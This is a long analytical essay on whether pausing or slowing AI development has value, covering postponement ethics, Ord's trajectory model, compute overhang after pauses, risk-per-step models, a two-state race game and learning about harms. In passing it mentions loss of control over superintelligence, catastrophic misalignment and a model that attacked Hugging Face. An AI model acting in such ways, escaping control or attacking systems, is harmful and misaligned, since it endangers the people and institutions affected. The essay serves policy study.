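Daniel Callahan, another bioethicist, disagrees with Harris and argues that an old person's death is sad but not tragic, while a child's death comes too early. If he is right, two postponements of the same length can differ greatly in value. Delaying the translator's loss of income by two years is useful to her if she is 35, but if she is 63 and plans to retire at 65, it spares her the harm altogether.

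### Hastening and failing to postpone

People judge hastening and postponing differently. If sandbags delay a town's flood from Monday to Tuesday, people don't say the sandbags caused it. If someone opens a sluice and the town floods a day early, people do say that person caused the flood. This may be partly because hastening an event leaves fewer chances to prevent it, while postponing it leaves more.

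The judgement changes if the delay affects how the harm comes about. If the sandbags gave way all at once and the wave knocked down houses that a slow flood would have spared, people would blame the sandbags. Similarly, a pause that pushed AI development into the military, which is one of Bostrom's worries, would be partly to blame for what the military's systems did.

Philosophers have long disputed whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes two approaches, comparing pairs of examples and analysing the distinction itself. For AI, one might compare a company that rushes out a system two years early with a parliament that declines to delay it for two years. Each costs a translator two years of income. She may have a stronger complaint against the company, but she loses the same amount either way, so the dispute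 affects who should answer for the harm more than how large it is.

### Who gets the extra time

Suppose a country has 4,000 translators, with 100 retiring and 100 joining each year, and an AI system will put all of them out of work. If the system arrives in 2030 instead of 2028, the same number of people lose their jobs, but translators do 8,000 more years of paid work, and 200 people retire who would otherwise have lost their jobs.

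Instead, 200 newcomers lose their jobs. The delay may have made them worse off, because they would have trained for something else if the system had arrived in 2028. A delay is therefore better for newcomers if everyone knows what is coming when it ends.

A longer delay changes who suffers the harm. On a person-affecting view that counts only people now alive, postponing a harm by 120 years is about as good as preventing it, because almost nobody alive today would be left to suffer it. On an impersonal view, the harm is just as large when it falls on different people. Many of those people would never have been born without the delay, so if their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that the delay made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

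Postponing a disaster until after our deaths may not spare us all of its harm. *After the Meteor Strike*, in the London Review of Books, describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who asks us to imagine knowing that a meteor will destroy all human life thirty days after we die naturally. We wouldn't lose a day of our own lives, yet he predicts "profound dismay" and thinks the projects we value would cease to matter. If he is right, the time gained by a delay is worth less when people know that disaster will follow.

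Most people enjoy their lives even though they know they will die, which is some evidence against applying Scheffler's prediction widely. Losing a profession is also much less final than extinction. Still, a student deciding in 2029 whether to spend four years learning to translate faces a mild version of the situation he describes.

James Lenman (2002) raises a more basic doubt in *On becoming extinct*. He argues that from an abstract, impersonal perspective it doesn't matter exactly when humanity disappears. People have good reasons to want it to continue, but these are personal, such as wanting successors who will think about them and their work. Michael Cholbi disagrees, arguing that someone who judges outcomes impersonally, by their consequences and by what people experience, has at least as much reason to hope that humanity continues.

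Lenman's argument works better against postponing extinction than against postponing a bad direction in AI development. Postponing extinction means that more people will live, and philosophers disagree about whether that makes the world better. But roughly the same people will be alive in 2028 and 2029 whether or not the translator's harm is postponed, and they will live better if it is.

### The future as an area under a curve

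The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, offers a way to add all this up. He draws a curve of how good things are for humanity at each moment, which can be called quality for short, and takes the area under the curve as the value of the future. If v(t) is quality at time t and the future lasts τ years, its total value is

V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt

This equals average quality multiplied by τ. A period in which life is worse than nothing lies below the axis and counts as negative.

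Ord assumes that value can be assigned to particular times and added up, so that a good decade counts the same whenever it comes. He also says that the framework leaves out parts of morality that don't concern value, such as personal freedoms and unbreakable rules. It therefore can't account for the complaint, from residents beside the planned data center, that nobody asked them.

Ord also refuses to count later years for less merely because they are later. Economists often discount later years in this way, which would make postponing a harm worthwhile almost by definition. At 3 per cent a year, a harm counts for 14 per cent less if it comes five years later. Ord replies that people seem roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others, and that there are strong moral reasons to treat people equally whenever they live. Any value postponement has in his framework must therefore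 come from something else.

Ord's question is what the world would gain if all progress moved forward by a short time δ. He splits the future into three pieces. Piece A is the next δ years, B is everything from then until humanity's end, and C is the δ years that would have followed if humanity had lasted longer. Without the advance, people get A and B. With it they skip A, and if humanity still ends on the same date, they get C as well. The change in value is

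C − A ≈ δ × (quality at the end − quality now)

If progress also brings the end forward by δ years, people lose A without reaching C. The change is then about −δ × current quality. *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Ord's essay setting out the argument for general readers, compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

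An asteroid or the death of the sun would end humanity on the same date however fast we progressed. If the cause were something people did, such as inventing a weapon that soon killed everyone, faster progress would make the end come sooner. Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely. He concludes that the usual case for faster progress is incomplete, because it depends on which kind we face and nobody knows that.

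### What the model implies for delay

Ord notes that the same mathematics covers delays, with the sign reversed. A delay of d years adds d more years like the present. If the end date is fixed, it also removes the last d years that the future would have had without the delay.

| | **End date fixed** | **End moves back too** |
|---|---|---|
| **Gain from a delay of d years** | d × (quality now − quality at the end) | d × quality now |
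| **If life is good now and will get better** | A loss | A gain |
| **If life is good now and will get worse** | A gain | A gain |

People who think AI is heading somewhere good therefore have to consider how good the final years will be. Suppose the chance that the end date is fixed is p. Each year of delay is then worth the quality of a year now minus p times the quality of a year at the end. If the final years are ten times as good as the present, delay is worthwhile only when p is below 10 per cent. If the final years are bad, delay is worthwhile at any p, provided life is good now.

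The translator could also draw the curve for her own career, which ends on her fixed retirement date rather than at extinction. But suppose a government will give one company a 20-year monopoly over the government's translation work, starting when the system is ready. If the system is two years late, the monopoly starts and ends two years later, so the bad period is just as long.

Pacing development at half speed for two years and then returning to full speed amounts to a one-year delay. Ord also models a permanent change of speed, which stretches or compresses the entire curve. If development ran 1 per cent slower forever and the end moved back accordingly, every stage would last about 1 per cent longer. That would make a good future 1 per cent better and a future that was bad overall 1 per cent worse. William MacAskill, a philosopher who commented on Ord's chapter, doubts that any change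 of speed could last so long. He argues that growth would probably level off or reach some limit, so the change would be only a one-time shift.

### Objections to the model

MacAskill also questions whether value accumulates year by year. If it comes from a fixed stock of resources, permanently changing the speed of progress makes no difference to the total. If the data center will eventually pump the residents' aquifer dry, for example, a two-year delay saves none of the water and is worth nothing if only the water matters. But it gives the residents two more years of using the water, which has value if the lives that depend on it matter. Most residents would count those lives, so Ord's version seems better suited to their case.

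MacAskill also objects that some delays could be far longer than the year Ord considers. Ord thinks that moving all progress by even a year would be very hard, and might take about as much work as everyone alive does in a year. But MacAskill points out that people might agree to a "Long Reflection", a period for resolving moral questions before taking irreversible steps, and put off settling space for a thousand years. He estimates that if humanity is going to meet expanding alien civilisations in about a billion years, each year of delay loses humanity about a millionth of the resources within reach. A thousand-year delay would therefore lose 0.1 per cent of them.

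This estimate is very speculative, but even if the figure were a hundred times higher, a two-year delay would be a small loss to people who mainly care about the distant future. This doesn't address Bostrom's point about people who would die waiting. Anyone who expects people to use those resources badly would not count the delay as a loss.

A third dispute is about whose lives the curve includes. In *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, a forum discussion of Ord's chapter, a reader asks why the curve should track humanity and not all sentient beings. Ord replies that he wants animals' well-being to count, though he finds it hard to fit into the curve. Counting animals could reverse the result. If the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs the good in human lives, quality is now below zero, and a delay prolongs a bad state. The delay would then help only if the future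 were even worse, or if people used the time to change it.

The formulas also assume that progress in every area shifts by the same amount of time, and Ord accepts that real efforts would shift some areas more than others. A pause on training AI models wouldn't stop unions recruiting, parliaments voting, medical researchers working or the company's lobbyists lobbying, so a pause on AI alone is unlikely to be a pure postponement. Ord doesn't claim that advancing all progress is bad, but he suggests in the Forethought essay that if it were, people might do better to speed up moral or institutional progress and perhaps even to delay technology.

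### Postponement and correction in numbers

An invented example compares the gain from postponement with the gain from correction. The example covers 100 years. Quality is +1 a year now and will be −1 a year once an AI project is complete. The project will be completed immediately unless someone delays it.

With no delay, the total is −100. A five-year delay gives five years at +1 and 95 years at −1, for a total of −90, so postponement alone gains 10. If people also use the five years to change the project's direction, so that the later years are worth +1 each, the total rises to +100, a further gain of 190. Any chance of that change above about 5.3 per cent is therefore worth more than the postponement itself.

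| | **Gain from postponement** | **Further gain if people correct the direction** | **Chance at which the two are equal** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20 years, end fixed** | 10 | 30 | 33% |
| **100 years, end fixed** | 10 | 190 | 5.3% |
| **100 years of the project, end moves back** | 5 | 200 | 2.5% |
| **1,000 years, end fixed** | 10 | 1,990 | 0.5% |

As the end date moves further away, the gain from postponement stays at 10 while the gain from correction keeps growing. Ord also finds, more generally, that the value of moving progress earlier or later doesn't grow with the length of the future, but the value of permanently improving it does.

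In this example, correction restores the quality people have now, so with a fixed end the break-even chance is d / (H − d), where d is the delay and H is the horizon. That chance doesn't depend on how bad the project is. If the translator has 20 working years left and gets a two-year delay, the two gains are equal when the chance is 2/18, or about 11 per cent.

These sums should count only the chance that the delay adds. If the translator's union has a 10 per cent chance of winning its law without the delay and 14 per cent with it, the delay adds 4 percentage points. The delay could also backfire if the owners used it to entrench themselves. If later years were then worth −2 instead of −1, everyone would lose another 95, and a 10.5 per cent chance of that would cancel the gain from postponement.

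Very small thresholds are also suspect. Over a million years the break-even chance is 0.0005 per cent, too small to tell apart from zero. MacAskill worries about a similar argument elsewhere in Ord's framework because extremely small probabilities determine its result. For effects that fade, Ord suggests the simple assumption that they last at full strength for a set time and then vanish. If a corrected project went back to its old direction after 20 years, the correction would be worth 40, and the break-even chance would rise to 25 per cent.

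People who discount the future also need better odds, because those who care less about later years get relatively more from the postponement itself. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the threshold over 100 years is 17 per cent, and it never falls below about 16 per cent, however long the horizon.

The example so far assumes that the direction is wrong, but many people aren't sure. Suppose each later year is worth −1 if the project is wrong and +3 if it is right. To someone 99 per cent sure that it is wrong, the five-year delay alone is worth 9.8. To someone 60 per cent sure, the delay is worth only 2, and below 50 per cent it is a loss unless it brings some chance of correction.

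Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) treats changing the date of lock-in and improving what people lock in as separate ways to influence the future. One of its examples of changing the date is using international agreements or limits on computing to postpone artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of the mental work people do. But its reason for postponing is that people would have more time to deliberate, so the value of the delay comes from the chance to make corrections.

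It also describes how protection from catastrophe can make the direction worse. Suppose a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero, but lock in more authoritarian control and lower the value of the future by 5 per cent. If a free future is worth 100, the expected value of the future is 99 without this government and 95 with it. A long AI halt that needed a similar government to enforce it could be worse overall than no halt, even if it prevented a catastrophe.

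### When delay only changes the date

Suppose that in the invented example people would have corrected the project on their own 20 years after it began. Without a delay, there are 20 bad years and 80 good ones, for a net total of 60. With a five-year delay, there are five good years, the same 20 bad ones, then 75 good ones, which still gives 60. In this case, critics of pauses are right that delay only postpones the harm.

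This result holds only if the bad period lasts equally long whenever it begins, life afterwards is as good as it was before, and nobody uses the delay to shorten or prevent the bad period. If the project is still bad at the horizon, a later start shortens the bad period, or at least adds good years before it.

Ord partly supports the idea that mistakes correct themselves. He thinks many supposedly permanent improvements would have happened eventually without anyone's special effort, and that improvements last best when people make them before a lock-in. MacAskill thinks this is too hopeful, because the people in charge later may not want the improvement. A company that controls most of the world's translation work, for instance, has little reason to give up that control even after it learns that translators were better off before.

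Even where a delay only postpones a harm, it may change who is harmed. If the translator retires in the fourth year of the delay, she misses the bad years, but someone who would have enjoyed the good years from year 20 has to wait until year 25.

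## Whether progress catches up after a pause

Ord's formulas count a two-year delay as two full years. But a two-year pause may delay AI by much less than that, and in the worst case by almost nothing.

Suppose governments everywhere stop training new frontier models from January 2027 to January 2029, and the translator had expected the system that will take most of her work to arrive in mid-2028. During the pause, manufacturers keep improving chips, companies keep building data centers, and researchers keep finding better training methods. When training resumes, the companies use all of this at once. This unused capacity is called an overhang, and if it is large enough, a system due in 2030 will still arrive in 2030. The system the translator expected can't arrive before the pause ends, so she gains somewhat more than six months.

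Now suppose only American companies stop. A Chinese developer carries on, reaches their level after a year and then passes them. The translator's system comes about a year late, and its owner is a company her union can influence even less. This is replacement, which can also happen inside one country, for example when a company moves a data center project to a town where it will face less scrutiny.

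### Belrose's case against a pause

Nora Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), combined the two mechanisms. She thought campaigners were imagining an ideal pause, and that a real one would cover a few Western countries and exempt hardware, because graphics chips have too many other uses. The computing power a given sum could buy had doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, and at that rate it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, AI would quickly become much more capable. Belrose thought almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from such jumps, because people make AI safe by watching each generation and correcting what goes wrong.

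In her account, replacement makes the jump worse. As other countries catch up, governments come under pressure to end the pause quickly, so they can't lift it in careful stages. Meanwhile, the least cautious researchers work remotely for laboratories abroad. She also expected alignment research to stall, as she thought it had before 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on and produced mostly theory.

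Her own figures suggest that a short pause would leave only a small hardware overhang. At the rate she gives, chips would improve by 15 per cent in the six months that the 2023 letter asked for, and by 74 per cent in two years. A bigger overhang would have to come from companies buying more chips or from researchers finding better methods.

Belrose's point about alignment research is out of date. She wrote that people could already align GPT-4 pretty well and that a pause would leave them with nothing stronger to study. A pause now would leave them with far more capable models, including the kind that attacked Hugging Face. Later proposals also deal with hardware. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty covers both chips and research into better algorithms. This would shrink the overhang but require strong enforcement powers. Belrose also opposed a worldwide pause, because she feared that a global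 authority able to enforce one could become a permanent tyranny.

A reader who replied to Belrose on LessWrong thought the dispute depended on whether other countries would join. Others saw a national pause as a stop-gap until governments agreed on international rules. Belrose answered that calling it a stop-gap doesn't make the agreement happen, and asked whether a pause that never led to an agreement would be worse than no pause. It might not be worse for the translator, since she would still have another year or so of income. It would be worse for someone whose main fear is that a less careful country will take the lead.

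### What happened to other technologies

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for technologies that depended on one important input, as AI depends on chips, and that stopped advancing for an outside reason, such as a war or a law, while the input kept improving. If overhang is common, a graph of such a technology's progress should show a steady trend, then a flat stretch, then a burst back to the old trend.

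He went through 135 entries in the Performance Curve Database, most of which track cost and production, and 21 case studies from an earlier AI Impacts project on sudden progress. That came to several hundred graphs. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised. He found no good example of overhang.

The closest match was the land speed record. Drivers stopped setting records in 1939, when the Second World War drew industry into other work, and made no significant progress until 1963. During those years engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, and after 1958 private buyers could get them more easily. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963. Speeds then rose very fast for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again.

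Other graphs showed progress catching up after a pause, but for other reasons. Optical cables, for example, stopped improving for a while and then caught up because the next design needed three changes at once. Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, seemed a more promising case because industry improved a great deal in those years. Heninger couldn't find good data on production costs, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become cheap.

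Land speed records are an odd comparison for AI. They had little practical value, the most expensive cars cost tens of millions of dollars at most, and engines improved because air forces and airlines wanted better ones. AI developers have much more money and more reason to hurry, which should make catching up easier. But they also buy a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a long pause would reduce chip makers' sales and slow progress in chips.

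Heninger offers other reasons why overhang might be rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and when biologists ended their moratorium on joining genetic material in 1975, they accepted stricter rules than they had before the moratorium. Investors also leave a field that governments might stop again. Investors may come back quickly, but students and researchers who have moved to other work are harder to win back.

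These reasons apply mainly to long bans. Few people would change careers because of a six-week delay, so a company could catch up completely after a short pause, though it would have less to catch up on. Heninger also doesn't count how many of his several hundred graphs show a pause with an outside cause. If only a handful do, finding one partial case of catching up is weaker evidence that progress rarely catches up. He calls his explanations speculative and still thinks overhang is plausible for AI, but not the most likely result of a pause.

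### What a developer does with the spare chips

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. Its total computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling the computing power for capability research doubles the speed of that research, so it speeds up even if its share stays the same. At full speed, the developer gives half of its computing power to capability research and takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work.

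Suppose this developer stops capability research for the first p months, keeps adding chips, and then goes back to its old half share. It follows from Gan's equations that it finishes in month T, where

2^(T/12) = 2^(p/12) + 2^(18/12) − 1

| Length of pause | Time needed after the pause | Delay that remains at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None |
| 6 months | 14.4 months | 2.4 months |
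| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |

So the developer makes up about half of the time lost to a two-year pause. In doing so, it compresses 18 months of development into six and a half, which leaves people much less time to see what each new system does before the next one arrives.

The developer could instead repeat the full-speed path exactly a year late. After a one-year wait it has four times as much computing power, so this would take an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest could go to safety research or customers. Whether an overhang undoes a pause therefore depends partly on what developers are allowed to do afterwards. The translator's union should ask for both a longer pause and a limit on capability research after it.

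Gan assumes that the pause doesn't affect the supply of chips, which Heninger doubts. If companies bought fewer chips while they waited, progress would make up less of the delay afterward.

### Danger per year and danger per step

Even if a pause delays AI, it may not make people safer. Suppose living with today's technology carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe every year, and people will be safe once they reach the next stage. The total risk is 9.6 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰) if they get there in 10 years, and 18.2 per cent if they slow down and take 20.

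If the danger comes from the steps themselves, such as switching on a new model whose behaviour nobody yet knows, slowing helps only if people improve their safeguards between steps. Ten steps that each carry a 1 per cent risk have a combined risk of about 9.6 per cent, whether they take ten years or twenty.

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), the economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner work this out formally. They write A for the level of technology and δ(A) for the yearly danger at that level. The total risk X is the danger at each level multiplied by the time people spend there:

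X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

The chance of surviving is e^(−X), where X is the cumulative risk. Moving through a range of technology twice as fast halves the risk from that range. If the danger never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping for good at a level that carries any danger also makes catastrophe certain, even if people would have reached safety by going on.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also expect richer societies to spend more on safety, because an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Risk could then rise and later fall as technology advances, and faster growth would bring the safer period sooner. But a short change of speed has little effect. In their worked example, the yearly risk starts at 0.1 per cent and people have about a 65 per cent chance of surviving. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage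 points. By the same reasoning, standing still for two years at the starting level of risk would lower it by about 0.13 points.

For the danger that comes from each new step, Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the yearly danger rises with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Halving the speed doubles the time the same progress takes, so the total risk is multiplied by 2^(1 − ζ). Speed therefore makes no difference if ζ is 1, but going half as fast halves the risk if ζ is 2, perhaps because hurried testers miss more faults. The 2025 version of the paper concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. But in a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth raises the danger from steps if that danger grows more than in proportion to the rate of experiments.

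This is a stronger argument against stopping all technology than against pausing AI. Their main result applies when every technology speeds up or slows down together. They also give a counterexample in which safeguards improve over time regardless of how fast other technology advances. In that case, speeding up dangerous technology can reduce the chance of survival to zero. A pause on AI training that lets safety research and lawmaking continue is closer to this counterexample.

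Both kinds of danger can be present at once. Suppose the next generation of AI carries a 10 per cent risk when it arrives and is safe afterwards, while today's systems carry a risk of 1 per cent a year. If a two-year delay halves the arrival risk, the total risk falls from 10 per cent to 6.9 per cent. If the delay cuts the arrival risk only to 9 per cent, the total rises to 10.8 per cent, so not waiting would be safer.

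The same distinction applies to lock-in, which may come with a new system or build up with every year of a pause. People who doubt the direction of AI development dispute the models' assumption that the technology path leads somewhere safe.

### When stopping serves a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines the common belief that no country will stop first because a rival would take its place. It uses a game between two states that could each build superintelligence. Each state chooses once, either to race or to pause. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the system. A state that pauses puts safety first and runs no such risk if it wins.

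A safe win is worth 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. If the winner loses control, both states lose C, which can be greater than 1 because the catastrophe may be worse than victory is good. When the rival pauses, a state does best to pause too if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

When the rival races, the state should still pause if

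C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

Here q is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. B measures how much racing helps and equals 0.15/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. For two evenly matched states (q = 1/2), the formulas give these values.

| | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
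| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Smaller prize, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if they think a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each does best to copy the other, as in Grace's third game, so the result depends on trust. Above 8.9, each does best not to race whatever the other does, so neither needs to trust the other. If racing carried only a 5 per cent risk, the lower threshold would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

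Replacement can happen when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice, with the other assumptions as in the top row. The leader should pause once C is above about 1.4, whatever its rival does, but the rival should join it only if C is above about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the rival continues.

Roussel and colleagues write that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited". They think it is growing, because governments act on the danger they perceive and more people now see a loss of control as very harmful. Their evidence includes the 2023 pause letter, a poll that year in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing extinction, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit. This evidence shows that concern has grown, but not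 that either leading state considers the danger great enough to stop. President Trump's promise to encourage superintelligence suggests that the United States doesn't yet. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

The game is greatly simplified, with only two states that each choose once and a race that ends when one wins. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium. Even when both states pause in the game, one of them still builds superintelligence, safely, and collects its full prize. The translator could lose her work in that outcome, and it would still be the best possible result for the winning state in the game.

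Doubts about direction could still make a pause more likely. If voters in both countries came to value even a safe win half as much, and the advantage over the rival also halved, the same catastrophe would be twice as bad by comparison. Two states at 1 in the top row would move to 2, where each would be willing to stop if the other did.

### What 2026 adds

Gan reports estimates from the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. If that is right, a pause in one country would give the translator about an extra year, however long the pause lasted. But these are forecasters' judgments, and Gan uses them in a model without testing them.

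The pauses that AI companies announced this year are a poor test of whether progress catches up. They lasted weeks, and some stopped only one kind of training, so a company could make up the lost time without outsiders noticing. A better test would follow a developer through a pause of several months, compare its progress with that of a rival that didn't pause, and record how many chips each added during that time. It would also need to measure how much the pause improved safety. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

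Catching up is more likely now than when Belrose and Heninger wrote, because AI now does part of the work of AI research. If a pause stopped only training, companies could have their existing models look for better methods throughout it, and those methods would be ready to use when it ended. A pause that also restricted this research would leave a smaller overhang, though inspectors would find the research harder to check than a large training run.

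## Whether moral judgement improves during a delay

A person who is unsure what values AI should have may want a delay to make up her mind. The translator has already made up hers and needs the time to get a law passed. For the undecided person, two extra years are worth little if people are just as unsure at the end, and they could do harm if people become more confident in a wrong view.

### The value of waiting to find out

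*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) gave economists a way to value this kind of waiting. Suppose a company wants to flood a wild valley for a dam. It can still build the dam in ten years if it waits, but it can't get the valley back after flooding it. Anyone who expects to learn more about the valley's value has a reason to wait, even if the dam looks slightly better today and she doesn't mind taking risks. The OECD calls the value of what people learn by waiting quasi-option value. It exists only when people are uncertain, can't undo the choice and have a chance to learn more.

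An invented case shows how this works for AI. Building a certain system is worth +100 if it turns out to be right and −100 if it turns out to be wrong, and the two are equally likely. Building it now is therefore worth 0 on average, the same as never building it. Waiting costs 5, and there is a probability q that people find out during the wait whether the system is right. If they do find out, half the time they build and gain 100, and half the time they refrain and lose nothing, so finding out is worth 50. Waiting is then worth

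50q − 5

This is positive if q is above 10 per cent. The threshold is higher for people who start out more confident.

| Chance that the system is right | Best choice without waiting | Waiting pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Don't build | Never pays |
| 40% | Don't build | 12.5% |
| 50% | Either | 10% |
| 80% | Build | 25% |
| 95% | Build | Breaks even at best |

So a person who is 99 per cent sure that a project is wrong shouldn't ask for time to study it, while a person who is 60 per cent sure might. *Information and the concept of option value* points out that option value can't exceed the value of the information itself, which limits what either person should give up for a delay. In the even case that limit is 50, however long people wait.

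The result also depends on the choice being hard to undo. If people could build the system, see at once whether it was right, and remove it at a loss of only 20, building now would be worth 40 on average. Waiting would be worth 35 + 10q, because people who waited and didn't find out could still build afterwards. Waiting would therefore be better only if q is above 50 per cent.

### Slower adoption while people watch for harm

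The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman work out a fuller version of this argument in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). They imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. There is some chance that the new technology will turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster, such as disinformation that damages democracy, or mass unemployment. Some of the sectors that have already switched won't be able to switch back, much as schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

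If both technologies suit every sector equally well, a sector should switch when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are the rates at which those technologies improve. μ is the chance that a disaster is coming, and λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is. η is the chance that the sector gets stuck, the damage is δ times the sector's output, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching, and the right side is what it can expect to lose by getting stuck.

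People learn just by waiting, because each year without a disaster lowers μ, the probability that there will be one. Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20 per cent and assume that a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. The least dangerous sectors should switch to the new technology first and the most dangerous last.

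In their example, the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, the discount rate is 4 per cent, half of the sectors that have switched would get stuck, and damages range from one to five times a sector's output. The last sector should switch after about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and after almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent. Their equations imply that the first sectors should switch after about 18 years in the slower case and about 9 in the faster one, so the faster-improving technology should be adopted sooner but take much longer to spread.

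A better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. It does more damage when people misuse it. Its benefits also grow for so long that starting a few years late hardly reduces them, while getting stuck with the damage is far worse. In the formula, ρ − g_N falls from 1.4 percentage points to 0.2, which makes the damage term seven times larger.

Companies won't wait this long on their own, because other people bear part of the damage. The more dangerous sectors may even adopt the technology first. A social media company, for instance, could profit from AI disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing each sector according to the damage it could do to others, or letting only the less dangerous sectors use the technology until a set date.

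They call this a first attempt, and their numbers are only illustrative. They admit that if rules could prevent the misuse, faster adoption might be best. Their advice concerns how fast people use a technology, not how fast developers improve it, so pausing training while every employer adopted today's systems would not follow their advice.

### Learning by using

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn the same amount no matter how few sectors use the technology. Joshua Gans (2024) changes this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* and gets a different answer. In his model, people discover a harm only by using the technology, and the more they use it, the more likely they are to notice the harm.

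Suppose using an AI system everywhere brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 40 per cent chance that it also does damage of 3 each time. If people could never learn whether the system was harmful, they should not use it, since each period of use would lose 0.2 on average. But suppose they can find out by using it fully for one period. They then continue in the second period only if it is harmless, which gains 0.6 on average. Ignoring discounting, the expected gain over both periods is 0.4, so people should start at once even though they expect a loss in the first period.

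This assumes that people can stop using the system. If they can't withdraw it from places that already use it, caution becomes worthwhile again, but it may not mean waiting. With a 30 per cent chance of harm, Gans's model implies that people do best to start in about 58 per cent of the places where they could use the system and extend it to the rest only if no harm appears.

This gives an undecided person a reason to favour trials. If she wants to know whether people should let AI make decisions for them, she may learn more from ten towns that try it than from another decade of discussion, provided the towns can reverse the decision.

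### Whether moral questions get answered

In both models, people recognise the harm once it appears, but moral mistakes often go unrecognised. People kept slaves for thousands of years, and many slave owners noticed nothing wrong. If a harm can continue without the people in charge noticing it, forty years in which they notice none are no evidence that it isn't there. This would be like setting λ to zero in Acemoglu and Lensman's formula for learning, so that μ never falls.

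Part of the doubt about AI's direction is factual, though. A few years of evidence could help show whether people are happier when AI does most of their work, whether they still understand the decisions AI makes for them, and whether they can reverse those decisions. Affected groups can also describe what a system has done to them, which is evidence developers often lack. But if people turned out to be contented and entirely dependent on AI, someone would still have to judge whether that was a good life, and more data wouldn't settle it.

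Moral opinion sometimes changes within a lifetime. British campaigners against the slave trade set up their main committee in 1787. Parliament ended the trade in 1807 and voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire in 1833. Almost everyone now regards this as moral progress. The reliability of such progress is harder to judge, because any change towards what people now believe will look to them like an improvement. The two reforms also came 20 and 46 years after the campaign began, and no current plan for pacing AI would last that long.

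### A long reflection

Some philosophers conclude that people need far more time. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction, then take as long as it needs to think about what kind of future would be best before doing anything it can't undo. William MacAskill defends a similar idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Both call this period the long reflection, and ordinary life would go on during it.

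Their case depends largely on how long the future could be. If the loss from waiting in the invented case were 0.1 instead of 5, in line with MacAskill's rough estimate for a thousand-year delay in settling space, waiting would be worthwhile whenever the chance of resolving the question was above 0.2 per cent. That threshold is as suspect as the other very small ones, and it doesn't account for the people who would die during the delay.

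MacAskill doesn't expect a full long reflection to happen. He would settle for a world in which different societies try out different ways of living and better ideas tend to prevail. But he notes that even there, people would first have to make some rules permanent to stop anyone from imposing their values permanently, and they would have to choose those rules before they had finished thinking.

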